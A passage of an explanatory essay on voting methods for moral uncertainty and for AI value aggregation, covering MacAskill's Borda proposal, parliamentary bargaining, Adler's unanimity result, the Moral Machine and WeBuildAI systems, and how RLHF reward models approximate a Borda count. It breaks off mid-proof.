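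A private adviser can also divide the money, an option that parliament lacked when it set a single time limit. Three donors who value a life at 10, 100 and 1,000 doublings can each fund the programmes that do best under their own weights. GiveWell suggested in 2020 that it might set aside money for grants that do well under other reasonable weights. In 2025 it was considering how to better accommodate moral views that put greater value on raising incomes.

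## Letting moral theories or ideal advisers vote

A single person can also be torn between conflicting moral views. A donor might think it fairly likely that people ought to produce as much wellbeing as they can, as utilitarians believe, and also fairly likely that some acts are wrong however much good they do. In 2016 the philosopher William MacAskill proposed that such a person should treat each moral theory as a voter and weight its vote by her credence in it, meaning how likely she thinks it is to be true. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) develops the proposal in detail.

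Many philosophers reject the idea that a person's moral uncertainty affects what she ought to do. In their view, if it is wrong to kill an innocent man, a person who kills him acts wrongly even if she was unsure whether it was wrong. In the interview *Will MacAskill on normative uncertainty*, MacAskill says that perhaps most philosophers deny that there is any "ought" that takes such uncertainty into account, and he calls their position "silly". The unsure person still has to do something, and some ways of deciding look better than others.

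### One person and three theories

Suppose a woman divides her credence among three theories, which rank options A, B and C as follows.

| Credence | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 per cent | A | B | C |
| 35 per cent | C | B | A |
| 25 per cent | B | C | A |

If she follows the likeliest theory, she chooses A, even though she is 60 per cent confident that A is the worst thing she could do. This method resembles plurality voting, which has the same weakness.

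MacAskill and his co-authors illustrate the same complaint with a judge who must try a man she believes is innocent while a mob outside threatens to riot. She should convict him according to the theory she thinks most likely, to which she gives 35 per cent. Conviction is the worst option under two other theories, to which she gives 34 and 31 per cent, and a retrial is the best or second-best option under all three. It is hard to believe that she should convict him because one theory is a single percentage point more likely than the next.

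Following the most likely theory also requires a way of counting theories. Someone might have 90 per cent credence in utilitarianism, spread evenly over ten versions of it, and 10 per cent in egoism. Each version of utilitarianism then gets only 9 per cent, so egoism is her most likely theory. She can avoid this by choosing the option most likely to be right, which is closer to a true plurality vote, but she would still choose A in the table and convict the innocent man.

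MacAskill and colleagues prefer a weighted mean where the theories supply enough information. If theory i has credence pᵢ and gives option X a value of vᵢ(X), the expected value of X is

p₁v₁(X) + p₂v₂(X) + … + pₙvₙ(X)

Suppose the three theories assign these values:

| Credence | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 per cent | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| 35 per cent | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| 25 per cent | 0 | 10 | 9 |
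| Expected value | 40 | 9.65 | 5.75 |

A wins because the decision is far more important on the first theory than on the others. But if the first row were 10, 1 and 0, the totals would be 4, 6.05 and 5.75, and B would win. In both versions of the row, the step from B to A is nine times the step from C to B. The versions differ only in how the first theory's unit compares with the other theories' units, and there may be no fact about that. Utilitarians think it right to kill one person to save fifty, and believers in absolute rights think it wrong, but nothing in either theory determines which side has more at stake.

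For theories that give numbers but share no unit, MacAskill and his co-authors rescale each theory's values so that they all have the same variance, a measure of how spread out the values are, and then take the weighted mean. In the example, B wins with 0.17, ahead of C with 0.11 and A with −0.28, and the result is the same for either version of the first row. Ted Lockhart had earlier suggested making the gap between the best and worst options the same for every theory. MacAskill and his co-authors object that this gives too much influence to theories that sort almost everything into "right" and "terribly wrong". If a woman had 1 per cent credence in an absolute ban on lying and 99 per cent in a utilitarianism whose worst outcome is ten billion people living in agony, Lockhart's rule would treat a lie as being as bad as that agony, so she could not lie to a murderer to save her family.

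Some theories give no numbers at all. Kant, on their reading, held that murder is worse than lying and lying worse than failing to help someone, but it makes no sense to ask which of these steps is bigger. When all the theories are like this, they recommend the Borda count, with each theory's points multiplied by its credence:

- A: 0.40 × 2 = 0.80
- B: 0.40 × 1 + 0.35 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.25
- C: 0.35 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.95

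B wins, although it is the first choice of the least likely theory. The same count tells the judge to order a retrial.

### Why Borda and not head-to-head votes

B is also the Condorcet winner here, since it beats A by 60 to 40 and C by 65 to 35. But the two methods can disagree, as they did over the share of income the well-off should give. MacAskill and his co-authors admit they find it hard to say which answer is better in such cases. Their argument for Borda depends on what happens when a person changes her mind.

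In their example, a military commander named Jane must take aid to a town through enemy territory. She can bomb a hospital to distract the enemy, which kills ten civilians but no soldiers, or bomb an ammunition factory, which kills ten engineers and some soldiers on both sides. She can also do neither, in which case more soldiers die on both sides, or equip her troops with heavy weapons, which kills all the enemy soldiers but few of her own. She divides her credence among five moral views, in sixteenths.

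| Credence | View | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Minimise deaths | hospital, factory, neither, weapons |
| 3 | Enemy soldiers' deaths do not count | weapons, hospital, factory, neither |
| 3 | The same, but killing as a means is slightly worse | weapons, hospital, neither, factory |
| 4 | Never kill civilians as a means | factory, neither, weapons, hospital |
| 1 | Never kill civilians or engineers as a means | neither, weapons, factory, hospital |

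There is no Condorcet winner, because the hospital beats the factory, the factory beats weapons, and weapons beat the hospital. The Simpson–Kramer method handles such cycles by choosing the option whose worst defeat is smallest. Here, that option is weapons, whose worst defeat is 10 to 6.

Jane then hears a good argument for the last view and raises its weight from 1 to 5, leaving the other four in their old proportions. The factory now wins because its worst defeat is by 11 to 9, while weapons lose to "neither" by 14 to 6. But the last view ranks weapons above the factory, so becoming more confident in that view has led Jane to a choice that is worse according to it.

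The Borda count never does this. Jane's scores start at 27 for the hospital, 26 for the factory, 24 for weapons and 19 for neither. After the argument they are 27, 30, 32 and 31, so she moves from the hospital, which the last view ranks bottom, to weapons, which it ranks second. Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that, with at least four options, every method that always elects a Condorcet winner can fail in the same way as Simpson–Kramer. MacAskill and his co-authors think this rules out all such methods, because people revise their moral credences all the time.

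This still leaves other rules that award points by rank. To single out Borda, MacAskill and his co-authors add the condition that all options tie if, for every pair, the credence that one is better equals the credence that the other is. If someone splits their credence evenly between a theory that ranks the options A, B, C and one that ranks them C, B, A, all three tie under Borda, but many people would choose B as a safe compromise. MacAskill and his co-authors reply that preferring B is a kind of risk aversion, which they have already rejected for cases where the theories supply numbers. A reader who thinks caution is reasonable when the stakes are moral has little reason to accept that reply.

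### One switch or two

Borda scores also depend on how finely someone divides the options. MacAskill and his co-authors take an example from the philosopher Graham Oddie, in which a runaway train will kill five people. Sophie can do nothing, flick a switch that diverts the train towards one person, or push a large man in front of it. She has 40 per cent credence in utilitarianism, which ranks the switch first, pushing second and doing nothing last. She splits the other 60 per cent evenly between two Kantian theories that both rank doing nothing first. One ranks the switch above pushing, and the other counts the two as equally wrong.

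Because of the tie, an option's score here is the number of options below it minus the number above it. The switch wins with 50, ahead of doing nothing with 40 and pushing with −90. But suppose Sophie notices that she can flick the switch to the left or to the right, with the same result. Doing nothing gains 60 points because it has one more option below it on the Kantian theories, and loses 40 because it has one more above it on utilitarianism. It now scores 60 and each version of the switch still scores 50, so on this method Sophie should let five people die just because the switch moves in two directions.

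The reply is to give every option a size, with the sizes adding up to 1, and to score each option by the total size of the options ranked above and below it, rather than by their number. If each of the original three options has a size of one third, the scores are 16.7 for switching, 13.3 for doing nothing and −30 for pushing. If switching is divided into two options, each has a size of one sixth, and the scores stay the same.

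This works only once someone has chosen the sizes, and the choice can change the result. In Sophie's case, the switch wins only if pushing the man takes up more than two sevenths of the total. Someone who started with four equal options, two of them switches, would give pushing a quarter and conclude that Sophie should do nothing. In *Normative uncertainty and social choice*, Tarsney (2019) doubts that there is any natural way to set the sizes without making the answer depend on morally irrelevant facts. He also objects that the Borda count treats theories that only rank options as though they also specified how much better one option is than another.

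Head-to-head votes avoid the problem with the switch, since doing nothing beats every alternative by 60 to 40 however many switches there are. Tarsney therefore returns to a Condorcet method, the uncovered set. Option A covers option B if A beats B and also beats everything B beats, and the rule permits every option that no other option covers. For Jane, it first permits the hospital, the factory and weapons. After she hears the argument for the last view, "neither" replaces the factory. The last view ranks "neither" first, so her new confidence in it no longer backfires. But the rule permits three of her four options both times, which gives little guidance to a commander who has to give an order.

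MacAskill and his co-authors are less sure about scoring each option only against the others available. With this method, removing an option can reverse the Borda order of those that remain, as happened with the 25 people at the start. Scoring each option against every conceivable alternative would prevent this, and they think a reasonable person might prefer that version even though nobody could work out the scores.

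### A parliament of theories

All these methods apply a formula to the theories' rankings or numbers. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops an idea of Nick Bostrom's that adds bargaining. The unsure person imagines a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to her credence in it. The delegates negotiate and then vote, and she does what they decide.

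One attraction of the parliament is that a theory cannot gain influence just because its stakes are enormous. With a weighted mean, the view that killing an insect is as bad as killing a person could dominate every decision, even if it had only a tiny credence. In the parliament, that view would have very few delegates.

Under ordinary majority voting, if more than half the delegates represented one theory, they would not need to negotiate. Newberry and Ord therefore have each option win with a probability equal to its share of the vote. For example, if theory 1's 70 delegates vote for one option and theory 2's 30 delegates vote for another, the first option has a 70% chance of winning.

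| Option | Value on theory 1 | Value on theory 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 10 |
| C | 6 | 6 |

If all the delegates vote for their favourite, A has a 70 per cent chance and B 30 per cent. The expected value is 7.3 on theory 1 and 3.7 on theory 2. Suppose 30 of theory 1's delegates agree to vote for C if all 30 of theory 2's do the same. A then has a 40 per cent chance and C 60 per cent, which raises the expected values to 7.6 and 4. Both sides gain, so they have a reason to make the deal. A weighted mean that used the numbers in the table as they stand would choose A.

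The delegates compare values only within their own theory, so the parliament needs no common unit. But their theories must assign numerical values to the options, because a delegate whose theory only ranks them could not say whether getting C for certain is better than a gamble between A and B. MacAskill proposed the Borda count for theories that only rank options.

Newberry and Ord don't want an unlucky draw to make someone act on a view they barely believe. So the delegates bargain as if chance will decide, but the option with the most votes wins. In the example, C wins by 60 to 40. Theory 1's delegates gave up votes because they expected 7.6 from the deal, but they got 6, less than the 7.3 they expected without it. If they had known the real rule, they could have used their majority to get A.

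In Newberry and Ord's own example, Kira is choosing dinner. She has 40 per cent credence that only human welfare matters, 30 per cent that vertebrate welfare does too, 10 per cent that all animals count, including clams, and 20 per cent that eating pork is always forbidden. She would enjoy pork pie most, then linguine with clams, then lentil curry. The theory she finds most likely recommends the pie, while the linguine is the option most likely to be permissible, at 50 per cent. Newberry and Ord think her parliament would settle on the curry, because no delegate would strongly object to it. This is plausible, but it is a guess, because the example does not include the values needed to work out how the bargaining would go.

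They also raise their own objections. If the rankings of three equally likely theories produce a majority cycle, the parliament's choices between pairs of options will be inconsistent. Making decisions separately can also lead to a series of choices that every theory ranks below some other series. The delegates could avoid this by settling all the decisions of a lifetime in one negotiation, but nobody could predict the result. Since real parliaments differ in almost every rule, a full specification might amount to "solving the problem of ideal governance".

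### Advisers who make the moral facts

MacAskill's voters are moral theories, one of which may be true, whereas the voters in the second proposal are idealised people whose preferences make moral claims true. According to ideal-adviser theories, one act is morally better than another because suitably idealised people would prefer it. Roderick Firth defended a version in 1952, and Michael Smith, Peter Railton and Richard Brandt later developed others. In *Aggregating Moral Preferences* (2016), Adler asks what the moral facts would be if many advisers disagreed.

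Smith thinks ideal advisers cannot disagree. A fully rational person's desires, he argues, must have a justification that other rational people could recognize. If two advisers know all the same facts and still want different things, neither has such a justification. Adler replies that this builds agreement into the definition of "rational". Two equally informed advisers could both ignore their own positions in society, yet one could favour high taxes for the sake of equality and the other lower taxes, because their parents taught them different values. Most economists would call both rational, since each has consistent preferences. Adler concludes that a reasonable person can accept or reject Smith's view, and goes on to ask what follows if it is false.

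He assumes that each adviser ranks the options consistently, though she may find some pairs impossible to compare, and that the moral ranking must be consistent in the same sense. He then sets these conditions:

- If every adviser prefers x to y, x is morally better. If every adviser thinks x at least as good as y, it is.
- All advisers count equally.
- Whether x is better than y depends only on how the advisers rank x and y.
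- The advisers might have any combination of rankings.

These are close to the conditions of Arrow's theorem, except that the moral ranking may have gaps. Adler proves that with three or more options, only one rule satisfies them. Under this Unanimity Rule, x is at least as good as y only if every adviser thinks so. If 99 advisers prefer x and one prefers y, neither is better, and they are not equally good. But if 99 are indifferent and one prefers x, then x is better.

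A simplified version of the argument shows why only unanimity is enough. Suppose the agreement of 99 advisers out of 100 were always enough. One adviser ranks B, C, A, another ranks C, A, B, and the other 98 rank A, B, C. Then 99 prefer A to B and 99 prefer B to C, so A must be better than C, although only 98 think so. If 98 are enough for A and C, they must be enough for any pair. Repeating the argument with two advisers holding each minority ranking lowers the number to 96, and doubling these groups each time lowers it to 92, 84, 68 and then 36. But if 36 were enough, an even split would make each option better than the other, which is impossible.

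If each of the three rankings in the first table of this section belongs to a different adviser, the Unanimity Rule yields no moral facts, because the advisers disagree about every pair.

The condition that advisers might have any combination of rankings is easy to doubt. Adler finds it hard to believe that an impartial adviser could rank torturing 100,000 babies above torturing none. He can more easily imagine advisers ranking an injury, a serious loss of liberty and a period of suffering in any order. On questions where the possible rankings are limited, such as to single-peaked ones, majority voting can satisfy the other conditions. But Adler also thinks that the same pattern of rankings should produce the same moral ranking whatever the question is. So if, for each number of options, there is at least one question on which advisers could disagree in every possible way, the Unanimity Rule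 applies to every question with three or more options.

One way out is to drop the condition that only the rankings of x and y matter, which would allow a Borda count. Adler is reluctant because it seems odd that a health policy on the same list could affect whether a policy that promotes happiness is better than one that protects liberty. He still thinks a person might accept this if moral comparisons would otherwise keep disappearing. Sophie's two switches make this harder to accept. A person who uses the Borda count to make a decision can treat its sensitivity to duplicate options as a flaw in the method, but if Borda scores made moral claims true, adding a copy of one option could change the moral facts about two others.

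The other option is to score each adviser's preferences by strength and add up the scores. Adler doubts that moral preferences have strengths to measure. People say that curing someone's headaches would improve his life more than a bigger television would, but nobody says that he should give to Oxfam rather than Greenpeace because it would bring him more "moral satisfaction". That may be right about satisfaction, but people do say that murder is much worse than lying, and many of the theories that MacAskill and his co-authors discuss make similar comparisons. The harder problem is putting two advisers' scores on a common scale.

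### From theories and advisers to people

The arithmetic is the same whether a moral theory has 40 per cent of one person's credence or the support of 40 people in a group of 100, so cycles and duplicate options cause the same problems in a group. *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* considers Borda voting for machines that are meant to follow the moral beliefs of a society whose members disagree. But some reasons for choosing a rule apply only to theories or ideal advisers.

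MacAskill and his co-authors ignore tactical voting because theories, unlike people, cannot misreport their rankings. Jane's problem has a counterpart in elections, where a voter can get a worse result by voting than by staying at home. This matters less for a committee with fixed membership than for one person whose credences change often.

Unlike a group of real people, Adler's advisers cannot be wrong when they all agree, because their agreement makes a moral claim true. A parliament that adopted the Unanimity Rule would also give every member a veto, and it could not conclude that "the options cannot be compared" when it has to write a specific number of weeks into a law.

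Theories and citizens also differ in how much their votes should count. A person can give a theory 1 per cent of the vote because she thinks it is probably false. She does nothing wrong if it loses every time, because a theory can't be treated unfairly, as MacAskill and his co-authors argue, following Andrew Sepielli. A citizen normally keeps a full vote even if everyone else is sure that she is wrong, and she has grounds for complaint if she never gets her way. She could also object to being misled about the voting rule while she bargains. Newberry and Ord can mislead their delegates about it because the delegates are imaginary.

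## Voting on whom a driverless car should spare

Visitors to a website called the Moral Machine decide whom a driverless car should kill when its brakes fail. A session consists of 13 dilemmas, and in each one the visitor has to pick one of two outcomes. In one dilemma, the car can hit pedestrians who are crossing on a green light, including a female doctor and a cat, or sacrifice its passengers, who include a girl and two elderly people.

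The MIT Media Lab built the site to study how people make such choices. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used the site's data, 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people, to automate the choices. Participants came from 233 countries and territories, according to *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences*. Views differ from place to place. For example, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton mention in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) that Swiss residents who answered the same questions had different preferences from people elsewhere.

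### From 18 million answers to one set of weights

Noothigattu and colleagues describe each outcome with 23 numbers: whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, how many there are in total, and how many there are of each of 20 types, such as pregnant women, male athletes and dogs.

A computer then fits a model to each person's answers. The model has one weight for each of the 23 numbers, and an outcome's score is the sum of its numbers multiplied by their weights. Since people are not perfectly consistent, the model adds random noise to each score. If β is a person's list of weights, the chance that they choose outcome x over outcome z is

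Φ(β·x − β·z)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50 per cent. If x is ahead by 1 it is 84 per cent, and if x is ahead by 2 it is 98 per cent. The computer looks for the weights that make the person's actual answers most likely. Chatbot developers fit similar models to people's comparisons, with a hidden Borda count as a side effect.

The third step is to average the 1.3 million lists of weights into one. The car's software would use this average only if there was no technical way to avoid a crash and the law did not settle the matter. It would then score every outcome still available and choose the one with the highest score. Noothigattu and colleagues average in advance because a car has a split second to react, too little time to run more than a million models.

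### Why the rules agree

Noothigattu and colleagues prove that most voting rules would give the same result as picking the highest score. They treat the averaged model as a population of voters whose rankings differ only because of the random noise.

The proof uses a condition called swap-dominance. Option A swap-dominates option B if every ranking with A above B is at least as common as the same ranking with A and B exchanged. With three options, for example, A > B > C must be at least as common as B > A > C, and A > C > B must be at least as common as B > C > A.

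An option that swap-dominates all the others wins, or ties for first place, under any rule that treats all voters and all options alike and under which rising in somebody's ranking never hurts an option. Suppose A swap-dominates the others, but such a rule elects B and not A. Wherever a ranking with A above B is more common than the same ranking with A and B exchanged, change the surplus ballots into the exchanged version. This only raises B and lowers A, so B still wins and A still loses. But the ballots are now the original ones with A and B exchanged, so a rule that treats options alike must elect A, which is a contradiction.

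Plurality and the Borda count both meet these conditions. Among the 25 people who disagreed about giving to the poor, 10 per cent swap-dominates 50 per cent, and 50 per cent does not beat 10 per cent under plurality, the Borda count or a head-to-head vote. But neither 1 nor 10 per cent swap-dominates the other, so the rules can rank those two differently.

In the averaged model, the option with the highest score always swap-dominates the rest, because all the rankings come from the same scores with the same amount of noise. The voting rules give the same result because averaging has already removed the real disagreement. For example, suppose a car can swerve left and save three passengers, swerve right and save three pedestrians, or scrape along the kerb and save two of each. A hundred voters fall into three groups.

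| People | Weight per passenger | Weight per pedestrian | Left | Right | Kerb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 2 | 30 | 6 | 24 |
| 35 | 2 | 10 | 6 | 30 | 24 |
| 25 | 10 | 8 | 30 | 24 | 36 |
| Average | 7.2 | 6.3 | 21.6 | 18.9 | 27 |

If these people vote, left wins under plurality with 40 first-place votes, while the kerb wins the Borda count with 125 points, against 105 for left and 70 for right. In the averaged model, nearly every imaginary voter ranks the kerb first, left second and right third, a ranking that only 25 of the 100 real people hold. Every reasonable rule therefore chooses the kerb in that model.

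Noothigattu and colleagues also prove that removing a losing option never changes the winner of a Borda count on the averaged model. Removing one could change the winner with the 25 people, but not when all the ballots come from one set of scores.

The arithmetic mean in the third step therefore decides the outcome, and it does not give everyone equal influence. Because the model assumes the same amount of noise for everyone, people who answer very consistently get larger weights. Suppose three people compare saving one pedestrian with saving one passenger. The first scores the pedestrian 2 points higher, and the other two score the passenger 0.9 points higher. Their chances of choosing the pedestrian are 98, 18 and 18 per cent, an average of 45 per cent, so a Borda count on the three separate models would favour the passenger. But the mean of the scores favours the pedestrian by 0.07, because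 the first person's very consistent answers outweigh those of the other two.

### How accurate is the system?

Noothigattu and colleagues first tested their method on simulated voters, whose true weights they knew. Each test dilemma had five options, and the correct answer was the one that won a Borda count based on the voters' true weights. With weights learned from 30 comparisons per voter, the method chose the correct answer 84.3 per cent of the time, and with 100 comparisons, 92.4 per cent of the time. In a separate test of the averaging step, accuracy reached 93.9 per cent as the number of voters grew.

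These simulated voters had only ten weights each. With 20 weights, 30 comparisons gave 74.6 per cent accuracy. The real participants made about 14 comparisons each and had 23 weights to estimate, so a typical person's answers would fit many different sets of weights. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that 14 comparisons may be too few, and point to later work that improved predictions by assuming individuals' weights come from a common distribution.

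For the real data, Noothigattu and colleagues compared the averaged model's choices with a Borda count on the separate fitted models, estimated by sampling voters. The two matched in 98.2 per cent of 3,000 test cases with two options, and in 95.1 per cent with ten, so averaging made little difference in this population. But both calculations use the same fitted models, so the test doesn't show that either would match a real vote. The researchers say they could not test this because they do not know how the 1.3 million people would have voted.

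### A minority that loses every dispute

Suppose 80 people care only about how many lives the car saves, and 20 care only about sparing people who are crossing legally. If each of the 80 gives one point per life saved and each of the 20 gives one point for legality, the average across all 100 is 0.8 points per life and 0.2 for legality.

The groups disagree when one outcome saves more lives and the other spares the people crossing legally. The first outcome saves at least one extra life, so it leads by at least 0.8 to 0.2. The minority loses every dispute, and would still do so if it had 49 members out of 100.

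Feffer and colleagues study a more general version with two groups, in which everyone in a group has the same weights. They represent each group's weights as an arrow and assume dilemmas are spread evenly in all directions. The groups disagree on half of all dilemmas when their arrows are 90 degrees apart, and on all of them at 180 degrees. The share of disputes that the minority wins is the angle between the average arrow and the majority's arrow, divided by the angle between the two groups' arrows. If groups of 80 and 20 people have arrows at right angles, the average arrow is about 14 degrees from the majority's, so the minority wins 14/90 of the disputes, or 15.6 per cent. The same formula gives the other figures in the table.

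| Angle between the groups | Dilemmas in dispute | Disputes won by a 20 per cent minority | Disputes won by a 40 per cent minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | one third | 18.2 per cent | 39.0 per cent |
| 90° | half | 15.6 per cent | 37.4 per cent |
| 120° | two thirds | 11.6 per cent | 34.1 per cent |
| 150° | five sixths | 6.0 per cent | 25.5 per cent |
| 180° | all | 0 | 0 |

The minority always wins less than its share of the population, and it does worst when it disagrees most.

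The majority can take even this away by misreporting its weights. In the example, it could claim a weight of 0.97 for lives and −0.25 for legality, as though it wanted to spare people who cross illegally. The average weight for legality is then 0.8 × (−0.25) + 0.2 × 1 = 0, so the majority wins every dispute. Feffer and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the two groups reach a stable outcome, in which neither can gain by changing its report. If the groups are close in size and almost completely opposed, there may be no stable outcome.

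### What the system's designers could reply

Defenders of averaging could point out that majority voting is worse for minorities. If the two groups voted on each dilemma separately, the 20 people would lose every dispute. In Feffer and colleagues' model, they win some disputes under averaging when everyone reports honestly. Taking the median of each weight doesn't help the minority either, because the median is always the majority's weight. People who find averaging tyrannical have at least as much reason to object to majority rule.

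One alternative is to pick a person at random and follow their weights. If the software made a new draw for each crash, a 20 per cent minority would win 20 per cent of disputes on average, and nobody would gain by lying. But two cars in identical crashes could kill different people because of the random draw. Feffer and colleagues note that economists have called such methods unattractive because they leave too much to chance.

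Strategic answers were probably not a serious problem in the existing data, because participants answered random dilemmas on a research website and had little reason to think their answers would influence how cars were programmed. This would change if a manufacturer announced that it would use the next million answers to program its cars.

Noothigattu and colleagues also suggest summarising voters with a few models instead of one, which could keep opposing groups separate. But they point out that the swap-dominance results would then no longer apply. The designers would have to choose a voting rule, and different rules could again produce different outcomes.

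### Quick answers to forced questions

Respondents chose to visit the site, so they were not a representative sample of any country. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) describes the site as an online "game". Noothigattu and colleagues accept that some users may have been poorly informed or hasty, but believe that averaging cancels out much of this noise.

Averaging people's judgments cancels out random mistakes but not shared prejudices. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) makes this objection to crowdsourced moral judgments in general. A crowd's average guess at the weight of an ox can be close to right, as in Galton's example, but in parts of Europe a majority is hostile to Roma people, and averaging would preserve that hostility. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) objects that another model based on Moral Machine answers measures only what people prefer, which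 need not be morally valuable.

Participants also had no way to say that a difference should not matter. In some dilemmas the groups differed mainly in sex, age or fitness. Suppose 70 people think the victims' sex is irrelevant and have a weight of 0, while 30 slightly favour women and have a weight of 0.1. The average weight is 0.03, so when a man and a woman are otherwise alike, the software will always save the woman, although 70 per cent of people think sex should not decide who is saved.

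The dilemmas also presented outcomes as certain, leaving out the probabilities of death and different degrees of injury that a real car would face. Noothigattu and colleagues list this as a limitation of the data and question whether the data should include sex and profession at all.

### Giving the votes to principles

Researchers at Delft University of Technology used the same data in 2023 to build a parliament of moral principles, as *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* describes. They selected 51,122 people who had answered all 13 dilemmas and had not taken part more than once. They then measured how often each person's choices fitted six principles:

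- save the most lives, including animals;
- save the most human lives;
- save the most years of human life;
- sacrifice the passengers rather than hit pedestrians;
- do the same, but if that is impossible, do not swerve;
- save pedestrians who are crossing legally.

The average scores determined how many of 100 delegates each principle received. The delegates then voted on the dilemmas by Borda count, by majority, or by letting the largest group decide. On average, decisions made by Borda count appeared to satisfy more of the six principles, but the researchers declined to claim that the method was better. The number of principles satisfied varied widely between dilemmas, with a standard deviation of about one.

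Each dilemma had only two options, so the Borda count differed from a majority vote only in letting delegates give both options zero points when their principle favoured neither. For example, if a car must kill either one passenger or one pedestrian, the delegates for saving the most lives have no reason to prefer either option. The study may therefore be better evidence about letting delegates abstain than about the Borda count.

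The results also depend on how the researchers turned moral theories into formulas. To count years of life, they assumed that children were 10, adults 35 and seniors 60, and that everyone would live to 85. Saving a child then counts for 75 years, three times the 25 years for saving a senior. If they had assumed that seniors were 75, saving a child would count for seven and a half times as much as saving a senior.

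The first two principles also agree whenever no animals are involved, so a person who saves the larger group supports both. Splitting one theory into two similar versions can therefore give that theory more delegates, much as splitting Sophie's switch into two changed her Borda scores. Virtue ethics got no delegates because the researchers could not find a good formula for it.

They also warn that software can learn the wrong version of a principle. If its training data has too few counterexamples, it might treat "halfway across the crossing" as "crossing legally". They conclude that describing the principles properly is the harder problem and should come before comparing voting rules.

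### A food charity where every model votes

Noothigattu and one of his co-authors, Ariel Procaccia, also worked on a system that keeps people's models separate. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues describe in *WeBuildAI* (2019) how they built it with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers take surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as shelters and food pantries. The charity's dispatchers chose the recipients by hand, and 20 per cent of the organisations received 70 per cent of the donations.

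Staff, recipient organisations, volunteers and donors built 23 models of how the charity should choose recipients for donations. Participants compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in factors such as travel time, local poverty and the date of their last donation. They could also write their own scoring rule. Of the 15 who completed every stage, ten chose the model trained on their comparisons and five chose the rule they had written. One participant kept his own rule because he thought policy should follow principles rather than case-by-case reactions. His rule predicted only 76 per cent of his later answers, while the trained model predicted 90 per cent.

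For each donation, every model ranks all eligible recipients, and a Borda count combines the rankings. This takes about five seconds, which is fast enough to allocate a food donation but too slow for a car about to crash.

All but one participant thought that some groups should have more influence than others. Lee and colleagues averaged the participants' proposed shares and divided each group's votes equally among its members' models.

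| Group | Share of the vote | Models | Share per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity staff | 46 per cent | 3 | 15.3 per cent |
| Recipient organisations | 24 per cent | 8 | 3.0 per cent |
| Volunteers | 19 per cent | 6 | 3.2 per cent |
| Donors | 11 per cent | 6 | 1.8 per cent |

One staff member's model therefore has more than eight times the weight of one donor's. Participants justified this by saying that staff know the whole operation, and even the donors gave themselves the lowest or joint-lowest weight. Unequal weights suit a question about how to run a service, where some people know more than others. They would be harder to justify for abortion or car crashes, where experience does not clearly make someone a better judge.

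Lee and colleagues did not build models for the people who eat the food. They relied on staff at the recipient organisations to represent these people, partly because the charity did not have their contact details. All but one of the participants were white.

The researchers then ran the system on 1,760 past donations and compared its choices with those of the dispatchers.

| | Dispatchers | Voting models |
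|---|---|---|
| Inequality between recipients (Gini index, 0 to 100) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the half that received least | about 5 per cent | about 20 per cent |
| Median poverty rate in recipients' areas | 18.3 per cent | 21.6 per cent |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The system spread donations more evenly and sent more food to poorer areas without longer journeys. Choosing recipients at random would have spread donations even more evenly, with a Gini index of 32, but would not have favoured poorer areas. Lee and colleagues did not compare the Borda count with other rules, so these gains do not show that it is better. Some of the improvement may come from considering every eligible recipient, since dispatchers tended to choose organisations they had recently used. The simulation included only some of the practical constraints dispatchers face.

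### Early systems

All three are early systems. Noothigattu and colleagues call theirs a proof of concept and do not report installing it in a car, and the Delft parliament voted only on stored answers. WeBuildAI came closest to practical use. Lee and colleagues added it to the charity's own software, but they measured its performance on past donations. It shows a dispatcher the top twelve recipients and how each group ranked them, and the dispatcher makes the final choice.

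*Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggested a Borda vote like WeBuildAI's as one way for contributors to govern an AI system built from many people's models. The researchers had not tried this, and they themselves ran the systems they tested.

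## The hidden Borda count in chatbot training

Chatbot developers also ask people to compare options in pairs, but unlike the designers of the food charity's system, they usually fit one model to everybody's comparisons. The result still comes close to a Borda count, although the method's designers had a single typical user in mind, not an electorate.

### How comparisons train a chatbot

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers start with a language model that already writes fluently, then take three steps:

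1. People known as raters read a question and two answers to it, and choose the better answer.
2. A computer uses these choices to fit a reward model, which gives every possible answer a score.
3. The developers train the chatbot to write answers with high scores. A penalty keeps it from drifting too far from the model they started with.

The second step normally uses the Bradley–Terry formula. If answers a and b have scores r(a) and r(b), the chance that a rater chooses a is

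σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Equal scores give a 50 per cent chance, a lead of 1 gives 73 per cent and a lead of 2 gives 88 per cent. As in the driverless car study, the computer looks for the scores that make the actual choices most likely.

The formula does not depend on who the rater is. If 60 per cent of raters always prefer one answer and 40 per cent always prefer the other, the first gets a lead of 0.41. It would get the same lead if every rater thought it slightly better but, through carelessness, chose it only 60 per cent of the time. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out that this treats raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared truth. That is reasonable when raters are checking arithmetic, but harder to defend when they disagree about whether it is ever right to lie.

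### Why the scores follow the Borda order

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when there is hidden context, the fitted scores rank answers by their average chance of winning a comparison, as a Borda count does. Hidden context is their term for anything that affects the raters' choices but isn't given to the reward model, such as who the rater is.

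Let p(a,c) be the share of raters who prefer a to c, and suppose raters compare every pair equally often. The computer then chooses the scores that maximise the sum of p(a,c) × log σ(r(a) − r(c)) over all ordered pairs. The proof takes four steps:

1. At the best fit, a tiny change in r(a) cannot improve the sum, so its derivative with respect to r(a) is zero. This derivative is the sum, over every other answer c, of p(a,c) − σ(r(a) − r(c)).
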